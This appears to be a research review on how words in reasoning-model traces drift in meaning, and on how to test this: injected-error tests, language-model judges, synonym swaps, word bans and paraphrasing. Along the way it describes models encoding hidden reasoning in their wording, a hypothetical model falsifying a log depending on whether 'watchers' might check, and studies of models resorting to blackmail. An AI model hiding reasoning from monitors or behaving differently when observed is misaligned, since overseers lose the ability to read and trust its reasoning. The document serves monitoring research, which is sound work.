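These changes depended on how the developers trained the model. When Kou and colleagues ran their own version of reinforcement learning on the same base for 400 steps, "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting rate, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step of the released run. In OLMo-3 7B Think, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5. The comma became more common again, and the word's contexts changed no more than the noise floor.

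### The injected-error test

A word can become more common and lose its comma without becoming less informative about errors. To measure how informative it is, Kou and colleagues inserted errors into the reasoning and checked whether the word followed. For each problem, they prepared a prefill (text placed in the model's trace that the model must continue from) with several correct steps. They also made a copy with one arithmetic error.

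In an invented example, both copies concern seven boxes of twelve eggs. The correct copy ends with "so there are 84 eggs", and the other with "so there are 94 eggs". A checkpoint continues each copy, and a program records whether a revision word appears in the next two sentences. Kou and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, counted any revision word or phrase from a list that included "hmm" and "actually". They also reported results for "wait" alone.

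The prefill may be off-distribution, meaning that the model would be unlikely to write it, which could make "wait" more likely whether or not there was an error. Comparing the two copies largely controls for this, because the inserted error is the only difference between them. The program also searches only for fixed spellings, so nobody has to judge whether the model really reconsidered.

The design differs from tests of whether a model can recover from a mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also inserts errors such as 3 + 4 = 6, but it scores whether the later reasoning and the final answer are right. A model could pass that test by using the correct number without writing "wait".

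The injected-error test gives a hit rate, which is the share of prefixes with an error after which the word appears, and a false-alarm rate, which is the same share for prefixes without an error. A model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate would also be 100%, so readers could not use the word to tell whether there was an error.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines the two rates into separate measures of sensitivity and bias. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, that the evidence varies along a bell curve, and that the response occurs when the evidence passes a threshold. Cases with an error have their own curve, centred further along the scale than the curve for cases without one. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. The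 criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0, lower rates give negative numbers and higher rates give positive ones. If $d'$ is 0, the word is equally likely to appear with or without an error. A positive $c$ means that misses are more frequent than false alarms, which is called a conservative response, and a negative $c$ means the reverse, called a liberal response.

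In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked human participants whether they had noticed anything unusual on a screen. About 71% said yes when an unexpected object had appeared, and 7.2% said yes when none had. These rates give a $c$ of 0.45, which means the participants as a group were conservative about reporting what they had seen.

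In OLMo-3's base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of prefixes with an error and 19.9% of those without one. These rates correspond to $z$ values of −0.073 and −0.845, so

$$d' = -0.073-(-0.845)=0.772,\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.073-0.845)=0.459$$

At the final checkpoint of RL-Zero, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, with $z$ values of 0.634 and −0.662:

$$d' = 0.634-(-0.662)=1.296,\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.634-0.662)=0.014$$

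Using the exact counts, Kou and colleagues report that $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29 and $c$ fell from 0.46 to 0.01. "Wait" distinguished errors from correct steps better than before, even though it also followed correct steps more often.

### More hits and more false alarms

Both rates can rise because the word's frequency depends on how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies. If the curves had stayed as far apart as in the base model and the threshold had dropped just enough to produce the later false-alarm rate of 25.4%, the hit rate would have risen only to about 54%. If instead the curves had moved apart and the threshold had stayed fixed relative to the curve for correct steps, the hit rate would have been about 67% and the false-alarm rate would have stayed at 19.9%. OLMo-3 seems to have changed in both ways, but most of the additional hits came from the curves moving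 farther apart.

The fall in $c$ overstates how much more readily the model came to write "wait" after correct steps. Because $c$ measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, it falls when the error curve moves away, even if the threshold doesn't move. The error curve's movement accounts for a little over half of the fall here. The false-alarm rate rose by only 5.5 percentage points, compared with 26.6 for the hit rate. These differences also support the conclusion about sensitivity without assuming that the curves are bell-shaped, which two rates can't test.

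How much a reader can infer from "wait" depends on how often the model makes errors. If 50 of every 1,000 steps contained an error and the rates from the test applied to all of them, "wait" would follow about 24 of the 50 errors and 189 of the 950 correct steps in the base model, so 11% of its uses would follow an error. At the final checkpoint, it would follow 37 errors and 241 correct steps, or 13%. A reader who assumed that each "wait" meant an error had just occurred would be wrong most of the time at either checkpoint. The reader could infer more from the word's absence at the final checkpoint than in the base model, because the share of steps not followed by "wait" that contained an error would fall from 3.4% to 1.8%.

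People say "wait, let me check that" about sums that turn out to be right, so a false alarm in this test isn't necessarily a misuse of English. A high false-alarm rate would limit what readers can infer about errors from "wait", but it wouldn't show that the word had lost its public meaning.

The results also differ between models. When Kou and colleagues counted all revision words, sensitivity in the OLMo-3 Think models changed only from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7B and from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32B. The 32B model's criterion became more conservative. A monitoring program that treats every "wait" as the same amount of doubt will therefore be more accurate for some checkpoints than for others, so its developers would need to run the injected-error test on the model they want to monitor.

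### The prediction that failed

Kou and colleagues had expected "wait" to lose its link to errors. Linguists call this kind of loss bleaching, as when the English phrase "going to", which once described movement, came to be used often just to mark the future. Before their main experiments, the researchers recorded a prediction that false alarms would rise during reinforcement learning and sensitivity would not.

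Training could plausibly change what "wait" signals. It reinforces everything in a successful attempt, so if "wait" often introduces a useful check, the word will become more common whether or not there was an error to find. The model could then learn to use "wait" to start a check even when it hasn't made a mistake.

Under the rule set in advance, the prediction would be rejected if $d'$ clearly increased by more than 0.25. The measure chosen in advance was $d'$ for revision words in general, which rose from 0.57 to 1.09 (95% interval for the final value, 0.97 to 1.24). False alarms rose from 34.7% to 37.8%. The prediction failed because the words had become more sensitive to errors.

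The result is more convincing because it contradicted what the researchers expected. It also shows the risk of judging a word by its strangest uses. Across many matched pairs, "wait" had become a better sign of errors, even though lines like "Wait, 2 is 2/1." look like evidence of bleaching. The increase in sensitivity fits a simpler explanation, that training made the model better at detecting arithmetic errors and the word continued to reflect this. That explanation is still a guess, because the test doesn't show what happened inside the model.

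### Using a language model to label revisions

A revision word may appear without any revision, so Kou and colleagues also tried to measure how often the model changed its reasoning. They defined a revision as a sentence that changes an earlier value, contradicts an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. They used another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge each sentence.

They then compared the judge's labels with human labels on 60 sentences from the base model and a late RL-Zero checkpoint. A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on a label for each sentence without knowing where it came from. The researchers weighted the results to estimate how often revisions occurred across all the traces.

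| Labels from | Revisions in the base model | Revisions at the late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became half as common according to the first judge's labels, but much more common according to the labels from people and the second judge. The first judge erred mostly on the base model's text, where it labelled far too many sentences as revisions.

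Its overall agreement with the panel did little to reveal this. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.64 for the first judge and 0.71 for the second. A single kappa for the whole sample can't show whether a judge makes more mistakes at one checkpoint than at another, which would make a trend across checkpoints unreliable. To check a trend, researchers need enough human labels from each checkpoint to estimate the judge's error rate there.

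The human labels are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the late checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The panel reached its labels through discussion, so there is no measure of how often its members would have agreed independently. Kou and colleagues therefore based their main claims on direct counts of words.

Other studies suggest that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the task. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports 83% agreement between language-model judges and people on backtracking. But those judges only had to decide whether one output showed more explicit backtracking than another, which is probably easier than deciding whether a single sentence is a revision. *BiasTrace* (2026) compared a judge's labels with human labels on 100 traces, for each type of reasoning separately, and dropped two types with kappa below 0.3.

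Agreement between several judges is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) took the majority vote of three models, one of which was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found a kappa of 0.72 among them. The models disagreed mostly about whether a sentence corrected an error or changed strategy. Where they agreed, they may have made the same mistake, which only a comparison with human labels could reveal.

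### Errors and training runs beyond the test

The injected-error test covers only arithmetic, so it can't show whether "wait" would follow a misread question, a false assumption or a plan to deceive the user. Even in arithmetic, an inserted error may stand out more than the model's own errors, which were probable enough for the model to write. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measures responses to the two kinds separately for this reason. The 73.7% hit rate could easily be lower for OLMo-3's own mistakes.

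Where an error appears can also matter. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 in a user's message but not in its own answer. Kou and colleagues placed errors in the model's own reasoning, so the rates they report may not apply to errors in a document the model is reading.

The RL-Zero results also come from one training run. The reported intervals cover variation from sampling text from the same checkpoints, but not variation between training runs. Kou and colleagues' own recipe had a different outcome, which suggests that the use of "wait" could have developed quite differently.

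### A signal may have no effect

The test changes what comes before "wait" and measures whether the word appears, so it doesn't measure the word's effect on what follows. If OLMo-3 would recheck its arithmetic whether or not it wrote "wait", the word would be idle in the sense of section 1, even though it would still help a reader find errors.

Conversely, expressions of uncertainty can affect a model's reasoning even when its own use of them is a poor guide to its errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that four open models were poor at flagging their own errors as they reasoned, yet expressions that the researchers inserted steered them away from wrong paths. Experiments that stop a model from writing "wait", such as those in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), test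 the word's effects more directly.

Kou and colleagues also inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after correct steps. According to the Qwen judge, "Wait," made a revision more likely than "Next," did, by 6.7 percentage points in the base model and 15.3 points at the final checkpoint. But this judge detected only about 27% of the revisions in 40 continuations that the panel had labelled. A separate program that looked for changed values found no clear difference between the two words, but another language model confirmed only five of the 50 flagged changes it checked. The researchers consider the experiment inconclusive, so it is still unknown whether "wait" made OLMo-3 reconsider.

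## What happens to the answer when one word is replaced by a synonym?

To find out whether a word affects the answer, researchers have to change the word and see what the model writes next. If "watchers" has its public meaning in a trace, replacing it with a synonym such as "onlookers" should lead to much the same answers. If the answers change more than they normally do after such an edit, the word probably has some effect that its public meaning doesn't explain.

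### Measuring the effect of one word

The researcher chooses one occurrence of the word and makes a copy of the trace in which only that word is different. The model then continues from each version many times, because it picks its words partly at random and can reach different answers from the same text. Each version produces a distribution of final answers. One simple measure of how far apart two distributions are is the total variation distance:

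$$D(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|$$

Here $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the shares of continuations that end in answer $a$. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two versions never lead to the same answer.

The distance can be above zero even if the word's meaning is irrelevant. Any edit may disturb the model, and two samples of answers will differ somewhat by chance. The researcher therefore makes another copy, in which a control word gets a synonym instead. The control should be an ordinary word of the same part of speech from a nearby sentence, and its synonym should be about as improbable in context as "onlookers". The effect of the substitution is the difference between the two distances:

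$$E = D(P_{\text{original}},P_{\text{swap}})-D(P_{\text{original}},P_{\text{control}})$$

All the versions need the same number of continuations, since small samples differ more by chance than large ones.

Suppose a model has to record a value in a log and could avoid a penalty by recording a false one. Its trace contains "watchers might check", after which it records the true value in 80% of continuations. Replacing "watchers" with "onlookers" lowers this to 65%. As a control, the researcher keeps "watchers" and replaces "log" with "record", which gives 76%. The distances from the original are 0.15 and 0.04, and the effect of "onlookers" is the difference, 0.11. Replacing "watchers" with "graders" gives 78%, a distance of 0.02 and an effect of −0.02, so "graders" changes the answers no more than the control edit does. In this trace, "watchers" seems to mean something closer to "graders"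 than to "onlookers".

The new word also has to be encoded in the tokens the model usually uses for it. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) explains that the same visible word can correspond to several token sequences. Many models have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the word without the space, and "unbelievable" can be either one token or three. An edited trace may therefore look normal but contain tokens that the model would rarely write. To catch this, the researcher can use the software that makes the edit to replace "watchers" with itself and check that the tokens stay the same.

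### What each possibility predicts

Replacing "watchers" with "onlookers" preserves the word's public meaning, while replacing it with "graders" preserves the suspected new one. Deleting the word shows whether it matters, and replacing it with an unrelated word such as "gardeners" shows whether any word would work in its place. The table applies these four edits to the constructed example. "Change" means a change in the answers beyond that of the control, and the two kinds of cue have separate rows because the predictions for them differ.

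| Possibility | "Onlookers" | "Graders" | Deletion | "Gardeners" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | No change | Change | Change | Change |
| Shifted sense | Change | No change | Change | Change |
| Idle word | No change | No change, unless "graders" has an effect of its own | No change | No change, unless "gardeners" has an effect of its own |
| Cue that triggers a habit | Change | Change | Change | Change |
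| Cue that gives room to compute | No change | As for an idle word | Change, but probably tiny | As for an idle word |
| Code | Change, in a direction that depends on the coded fact | Same | Same | Same |

The first two rows differ only if the task gives the model a reason to treat onlookers and graders differently. If the model records the true value whenever anybody might check, both replacements will leave the answers unchanged. The researcher can test this beforehand by stating in the prompt that onlookers will check the log, or that graders will.

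Habits and codes are hard to tell apart because every edit removes the original word. In section 1's example of a code, the model writes "ledger" when an earlier total is even and "register" when it is odd. Replacing either word with the other should make the model continue as if the total had the opposite parity. A habit would not depend on the total in this way. But a researcher can look for this pattern only after guessing what the code records.

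No synonym is exact, so a changed answer may only reflect a difference in connotation. "Onlookers" suggests bystanders, while "watchers" could be guards on duty, and a model using both words in their ordinary senses might be more careful around guards. Researchers should try several synonyms, such as "observers" and "lookouts". If they all change the answers in the same direction, connotation is a less likely explanation.

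A replacement can also have a large effect of its own. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen series, on a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, with the puzzle's actions and properties renamed but its logic unchanged. The model's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the names. It did worst with names that suggested reversible actions, such as "open" and "close", or that belonged together in another domain, such as gardening. Random strings weren't neutral either, because they led the model to recognise the puzzle, and its reasoning traces shrank from 15,000–20,000 tokens to about 2,000.

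Those names were in the prompt and applied throughout the puzzle, so a single new word in a trace would probably matter less. Still, "gardeners" can't be treated as a neutral replacement. A researcher who tries only one unrelated word could easily mistake that word's effect for the effect of losing "watchers", so averaging over several unrelated words would be better.

The right word for the suspected sense may also differ between models. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs produced different linguistic habits even when they started from the same model and data. "Graders" might therefore be a good substitute for "watchers" in one model and a poor one in another. Researchers have to find the candidate meaning in the tested model's own traces, by comparing uses as in section 2.

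### Keeping or regenerating the later text

After replacing the word, the researcher can keep the rest of the trace and have the model write only the final answer, or discard the rest and have the model write it again. Suppose the original trace contains "watchers might check, so I should record the true value. The true value is 7," and the researcher replaces "watchers." If the text after that word stays, the model will probably record 7 whatever the replacement is, even if "watchers" was the reason it wrote that text. So when the later text is kept, an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the word didn't matter.

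If the answer changes even when the later text is kept, the model still uses the word when it writes the answer, in addition to anything the word contributed to the sentences in between. This result is more informative than a change after the text is regenerated, because regenerating measures both effects together. Regenerating is better for finding out whether a word has any effect at all.

Which parts of a trace seem to matter can depend on what the model is allowed to write after a change. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of each sentence in two ways. When they stopped the trace before or after the sentence and made the model answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model write the rest of the trace, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered more. A plan can't help much if the model has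 no chance to carry it out, and the same would be true of a word that works by starting a check.

They also restricted their tests to cases where the answer could still change. They picked ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and they ignored the part of each trace beyond the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. A synonym test needs similar limits, because replacing "watchers" once the answer is settled will almost always leave the answer unchanged.

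When the model regenerates the text after a word is replaced, it may write the original word again. After "onlookers might check", for example, it could refer to "watchers" two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with whole sentences in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. They counted how many times they had to intervene before a sentence's content stayed out of the trace, and called this number the sentence's resilience. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four interventions and made almost no difference to whether the model blackmailed anyone. Completely removing the content of blackmail plans had a larger effect. A simpler measure that ignored reappearances had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

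Macar and colleagues measured the effect of a sentence's absence using only continuations in which its content never came back. Doing the same for a word could bias the result. If a continuation never mentions watchers again, the model may have stopped considering the risk of being caught, and might record a false value for that reason. Banning "watchers" from all later text would avoid this selection bias, but a fair comparison would require the same ban after the original and control versions.

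### Banning "wait" and similar words

A literature search found no experiment that replaced a drifted word such as "watchers" with synonyms inside a trace, although one may exist. Kou and colleagues report that earlier interventions deleted, appended or inserted words like "wait". Their comparison of "Wait," with "Next," is close to a substitution, but "next" is not a synonym for "wait", and the result was inconclusive. Sullivan and Koller swapped whole traces rather than single words. Outsiders can't run the full test on o3 because it requires editing the model's reasoning and letting it continue.

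There is more evidence about what happens when researchers stop a model from writing certain words at all. At each step, a language model scores every possible token, and the scores determine how likely it is to write each one. Researchers can ban a word by making the scores of its tokens extremely low. The model then has to choose something else to write, and it also writes the text that follows.

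In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Chenlong Wang and colleagues banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check" and "now". They also banned variants such as "WAIT". The table gives the accuracy of three models trained by reinforcement learning, without and with the ban, on problems from two American mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME.

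| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Accuracy stayed about the same while the output became shorter. Many of the differences are too small to interpret. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and QwQ-32B attempted each one five times, so its two-point fall in accuracy is a difference of three attempts out of 150.

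The ban hurt smaller Qwen3 models more when they had learned to reason by distillation, or training on another model's outputs. Their accuracy fell by more than five percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on the structure of the traces they learned from. Without the usual words, they may fail to check their work on hard problems.

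The larger models could do without the banned words. In one solution under the ban, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root and checked its result in the original equations, but it may have found other ways to start a check. Because a ban leaves the choice of substitute to the model, it can't distinguish a word that does nothing from one the model can easily replace.

The results in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seem to suggest the opposite. The paper identified steps in a trace where the model's internal state became much more strongly related to the correct answer. These made up 0.5% to 5% of steps, depending on the model, and often corresponded to words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Banning these "thinking tokens" significantly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at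 random, had little or no effect.

The random tokens are a weaker control than they appear, because a model's vocabulary contains many tokens that almost never occur in a mathematical solution, and banning those wouldn't affect accuracy. A fairer comparison would ban words that the model writes about as often as "so" and "wait". Qian and colleagues also observed that accuracy didn't fall steadily as they banned more tokens, and sometimes rose temporarily. When they banned "Wait", the model could write "But wait" instead, since the capitalised and lower-case words are different tokens.

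The two studies may disagree partly because they used different models. Most of Qian and colleagues' models were distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and Wang and colleagues found that performance dropped most in distilled models. The banned words also differed, with Qian and colleagues' thinking tokens including "So" and "Let", which often begin a step in a proof.

*Oops, Wait*, by Hwang and colleagues, reports accuracies for bans on smaller groups of words, averaged over AIME 2024, the MATH benchmark and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each model, the researchers identified one group of words that were more likely to start a paragraph in correct traces and another group that were more likely to do so in incorrect traces. They then banned one group or both.

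| Model | No ban | Words from correct traces banned | Words from incorrect traces banned | Both banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

The first row shows why correlations can't replace interventions. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "wait" at the start of a paragraph was 25.8% in incorrect traces and 15.4% in correct ones. But when the researchers banned the group of words that included "wait", accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The word is therefore less likely to cause the errors than to appear more often on problems the model finds hard.

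The ban still doesn't isolate the effect of "wait", because the group also contained "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if". QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by even more, 4.6 points, although its group of words from incorrect traces ("this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively") didn't include "wait". The third model, s1.1-32B, learned to reason from only about 1,000 traces, and it did better when it couldn't use words associated with correct answers. Hwang and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational and call for interventions on individual uses of "wait".

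Banning a word can lower accuracy because the word's ordinary meaning is useful. People would also find it harder to write a proof without "if". A fall in accuracy after a ban is therefore not evidence that the word carries hidden load. A synonym test can separate the two explanations, since a good synonym preserves the public meaning and removes only the particular word.

### Replacements that the model might have written

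The model might never have written "onlookers might check" in that trace. Such off-distribution text can disturb the model, but it may also have little effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into traces that were leading to blackmail or whistleblowing. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. Most insertions had almost no effect on what the model eventually did.

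The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model generate many possible sentences at that point and inserted ones with the intended meaning. In some cases, these insertions eliminated the blackmail completely. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby text, compared with 11.4% of the model-generated ones. So if replacing "watchers" with "onlookers" leaves the answers unchanged, the model may have ignored an unnatural edit, and "watchers" could still have a hidden meaning.

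Generating the alternatives from the model itself is the basis of the resampling method in *Thought Anchors*. To measure the importance of a sentence $S$, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after it, and 100 times from just before it. In the second case the model wrote a new sentence, $T$, in place of $S$. They discarded the continuations in which $T$ meant nearly the same as $S$, using another model to score the similarity. They then compared the answers:

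$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer when $S$ is present, and $A'$ is the answer when $T$ replaces $S$. The notation $T\not\approx S$ means the two sentences differ in meaning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

This supports a causal conclusion because all the continuations share the same earlier text. As section 1 explained, the model carries nothing forward except the text, so the only systematic difference between the groups is the next sentence. However, $S$ and $T$ may differ in many words, so a large importance score doesn't show which word was responsible.

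For a synonym test, researchers could reverse the filter and keep new sentences that mean nearly the same as the original by ordinary standards but don't contain "watchers". If those sentences led to different answers, public meaning would not easily explain the difference. A model trained on ordinary English would score the similarity, which helps here because it would probably treat "watchers" as close to "observers" even if the reasoning model uses the word differently.

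Researchers with access to the model's probabilities could also work with single words. Just before "watchers", the model might assign 40% to "watchers", 10% to "graders" and 5% to "observers". All three would be natural continuations, so the researcher could insert each one and regenerate the rest. If "onlookers" had a probability of one in a million, it would be a poor choice. Some drifted words may have no natural synonym left in the places where the model uses them, so the researcher would have to use an unlikely word. The result would then depend heavily on how well the control matches that word.

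### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the model answers correctly 70% of the time with the control edit and 65% of the time with the synonym. If both edits lower accuracy and each answer is simply right or wrong, the effect $E$ is the difference between these two figures, 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each version is about

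$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.21+0.2275)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}370$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. The original, the control and the four edits in the table of predictions would need about 8,200 runs in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

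| Fall in accuracy | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 90 |
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,300 |

With 100 runs per version, the number Bogdan and colleagues used for each sentence, a researcher could reliably detect only falls of about 19 points or more. A sentence that sets the plan for a whole solution may have an effect that large, but a single word will often have a smaller one.

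These figures assume independent runs. Repeated continuations of one trace are independent samples of what follows that trace, but they show only the word's effect there. To learn about the word in general, researchers need many traces, and runs from the same trace tend to resemble each other. With ten runs from each of 137 traces and a correlation of 0.3 between runs from the same trace, the 1,370 runs would give only as much information as about 370 independent ones. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by testing every version of the word in every trace, so that differences between traces cancel out.

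A word's effect is especially hard to detect in average accuracy when the word matters only occasionally. If "watchers" has a hidden meaning in 1% of its uses, replacing it everywhere can change average accuracy by at most one percentage point, and only if every one of those uses goes from certain success to certain failure. If the swap lowers accuracy by 30 points in those uses, the average falls by 0.3 points, which would take roughly 370,000 runs per version to detect. Yet those rare uses could be the most important ones for monitoring the model, such as those where it might falsify a log.

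Testing occurrences individually is more efficient. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 uses of "watchers" with 100 runs per version, and ten of them have a hidden load that changes accuracy by 30 points. The test will probably find all ten, but at the 5% level it will also flag about 50 of the other 990 by chance. Repeating the test on the flagged uses with fresh runs should leave the ten real cases and two or three false ones. Researchers could reduce the number of runs further by starting with uses that already look suspicious, such as those where "watchers" doesn't plausibly refer to anything in the story, but they would miss a hidden load in sentences that look ordinary.

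## What happens when the whole trace is paraphrased?

Replacing a single word may affect accuracy too little to detect without thousands of runs. Researchers can instead paraphrase the whole trace, which changes every suspicious word at once. If many words each had a small effect, or if the model spread a code over hundreds of them, the combined effect on accuracy might be large enough to measure. However, a change in accuracy wouldn't show which words were responsible.

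A second language model, the paraphraser, usually rewords the trace and is instructed to keep the content but change the wording. Researchers have used the paraphrased traces in three ways, which detect different kinds of dependence on wording.

### Three uses of a paraphrase

In section 1's example of a code, the model writes "ledger" when an earlier total is even and "register" when it is odd. If the paraphraser replaces both words with "accounts", the new text no longer shows whether the total was even.

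A researcher can put the reworded text back into the trace as a prefill and have the model finish. If the rest of the problem depends on whether the total was even, and the model can't easily work that out again, it will make more mistakes. The researcher can also pause the model after each paragraph and replace that paragraph with a paraphrase, so that the model never reads its own wording from earlier paragraphs. Or the researcher can train a new model on paraphrased traces and compare it with one trained on the originals. If the code was necessary for solving the problems, the model trained on paraphrases should do worse.

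| Use of the paraphrase | Dependence on wording it can detect | Dependence it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reword text the model has already written, then let it finish | The rest of the trace or the answer relies on the replaced wording | The model writes the code again after the reworded part |
| Reword each paragraph while the model is reasoning | Any paragraph relies on the wording of earlier ones | The model writes and uses the code within one paragraph |
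| Train a new model on reworded traces | A new model needs the original wording to learn to solve the problems | The new model can't learn the code from the originals, or it learns a reworded version of the code |

### An early test on short traces

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reworded text that a model had already written. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including algebra problems and school science. They prompted the model to reason step by step, and its traces averaged four sentences.

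Lanham and colleagues had a paraphraser reword the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. They didn't show it the question, so it was unlikely to steer the text towards a correct answer. The assistant then finished its reasoning from the reworded part and answered. The last sentences of a trace almost always state the answer, which the assistant would have repeated, so the researchers didn't reword whole traces.

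Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all the question sets, no matter how much of the trace the paraphraser reworded. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the trace's phrasing was unlikely to encode information responsible for the benefit of reasoning.

On most of these questions, though, reasoning helped little, so paraphrasing had little benefit to remove. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, but by less than five percentage points on every other set, and it lowered accuracy on one. On the easiest science questions the gain was 0.8 points, so even if a code had produced all of it, removing the code would barely have changed accuracy. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the algebra problems. The model was also trained on human ratings of its responses, not with the long outcome-based reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models,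 so its wording had less opportunity to drift.

### Training on paraphrased traces

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Fabien Roger, Anthropic, 2025) applies the training method to a reasoning model. Roger collected 10,000 traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which led to correct answers on math problems. Roger then had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them, with instructions to follow certain style rules and use common formatting. Roger dropped both versions when the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original, which happened about 10% of the time.

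He then fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, one on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. Each copy learned the style of its training traces, so the second reasoned in the paraphraser's style without any intervention during the test. This avoids much of the problem of off-distribution text, because the model produces the wording itself.

The two copies had very similar accuracy on 1,500 questions from the MATH benchmark, with one attempt per question. Roger later calculated a bound that implies a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. He concluded that encoded reasoning, meaning reasoning hidden in the form of the text, did not play a significant role in this checkpoint's performance on MATH.

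Several variations mostly supported this conclusion:

- **Paraphrasing in chunks.** With a slightly different prompt and each trace cut into pieces, the paraphrases had a less consistent style. Models trained on them did slightly worse than models trained on the originals. Roger didn't filter these paraphrases by length, so the comparison with the main result is inexact. He first wrote that small models suffered most, but removed this when a reader questioned it.
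- **Weaker base models.** Four weaker models reached much lower accuracy, but it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases.
- **Missing words.** One of the weaker models learned from traces with words deleted at random. Deleting 5% of the words lowered its accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more, with no significant difference between original and paraphrased traces. Roger calls this ambiguous, because a base model has trouble imitating damaged text whether or not the text contains a code.
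- **No reasoning.** Models that learned to answer with an empty trace, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly. Extra room to compute therefore can't explain the benefit of the traces.

Anthropic later repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Training on paraphrased traces again didn't reduce performance, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

### "This is wrong"

The paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning of what they replaced. In one of Anthropic's examples, the original model correctly worked out that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then wrote "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphraser turned the hesitation into "This is wrong." It also used those words to replace a remark that an approach had become too complicated.

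The model that learned from the paraphrases picked up the phrase. On the same problem, it correctly gives the cosine and sine of 330° and immediately writes "This is wrong. Let's try something different." It then gives the correct values again, and this time wrongly objects that the cosine should be negative.

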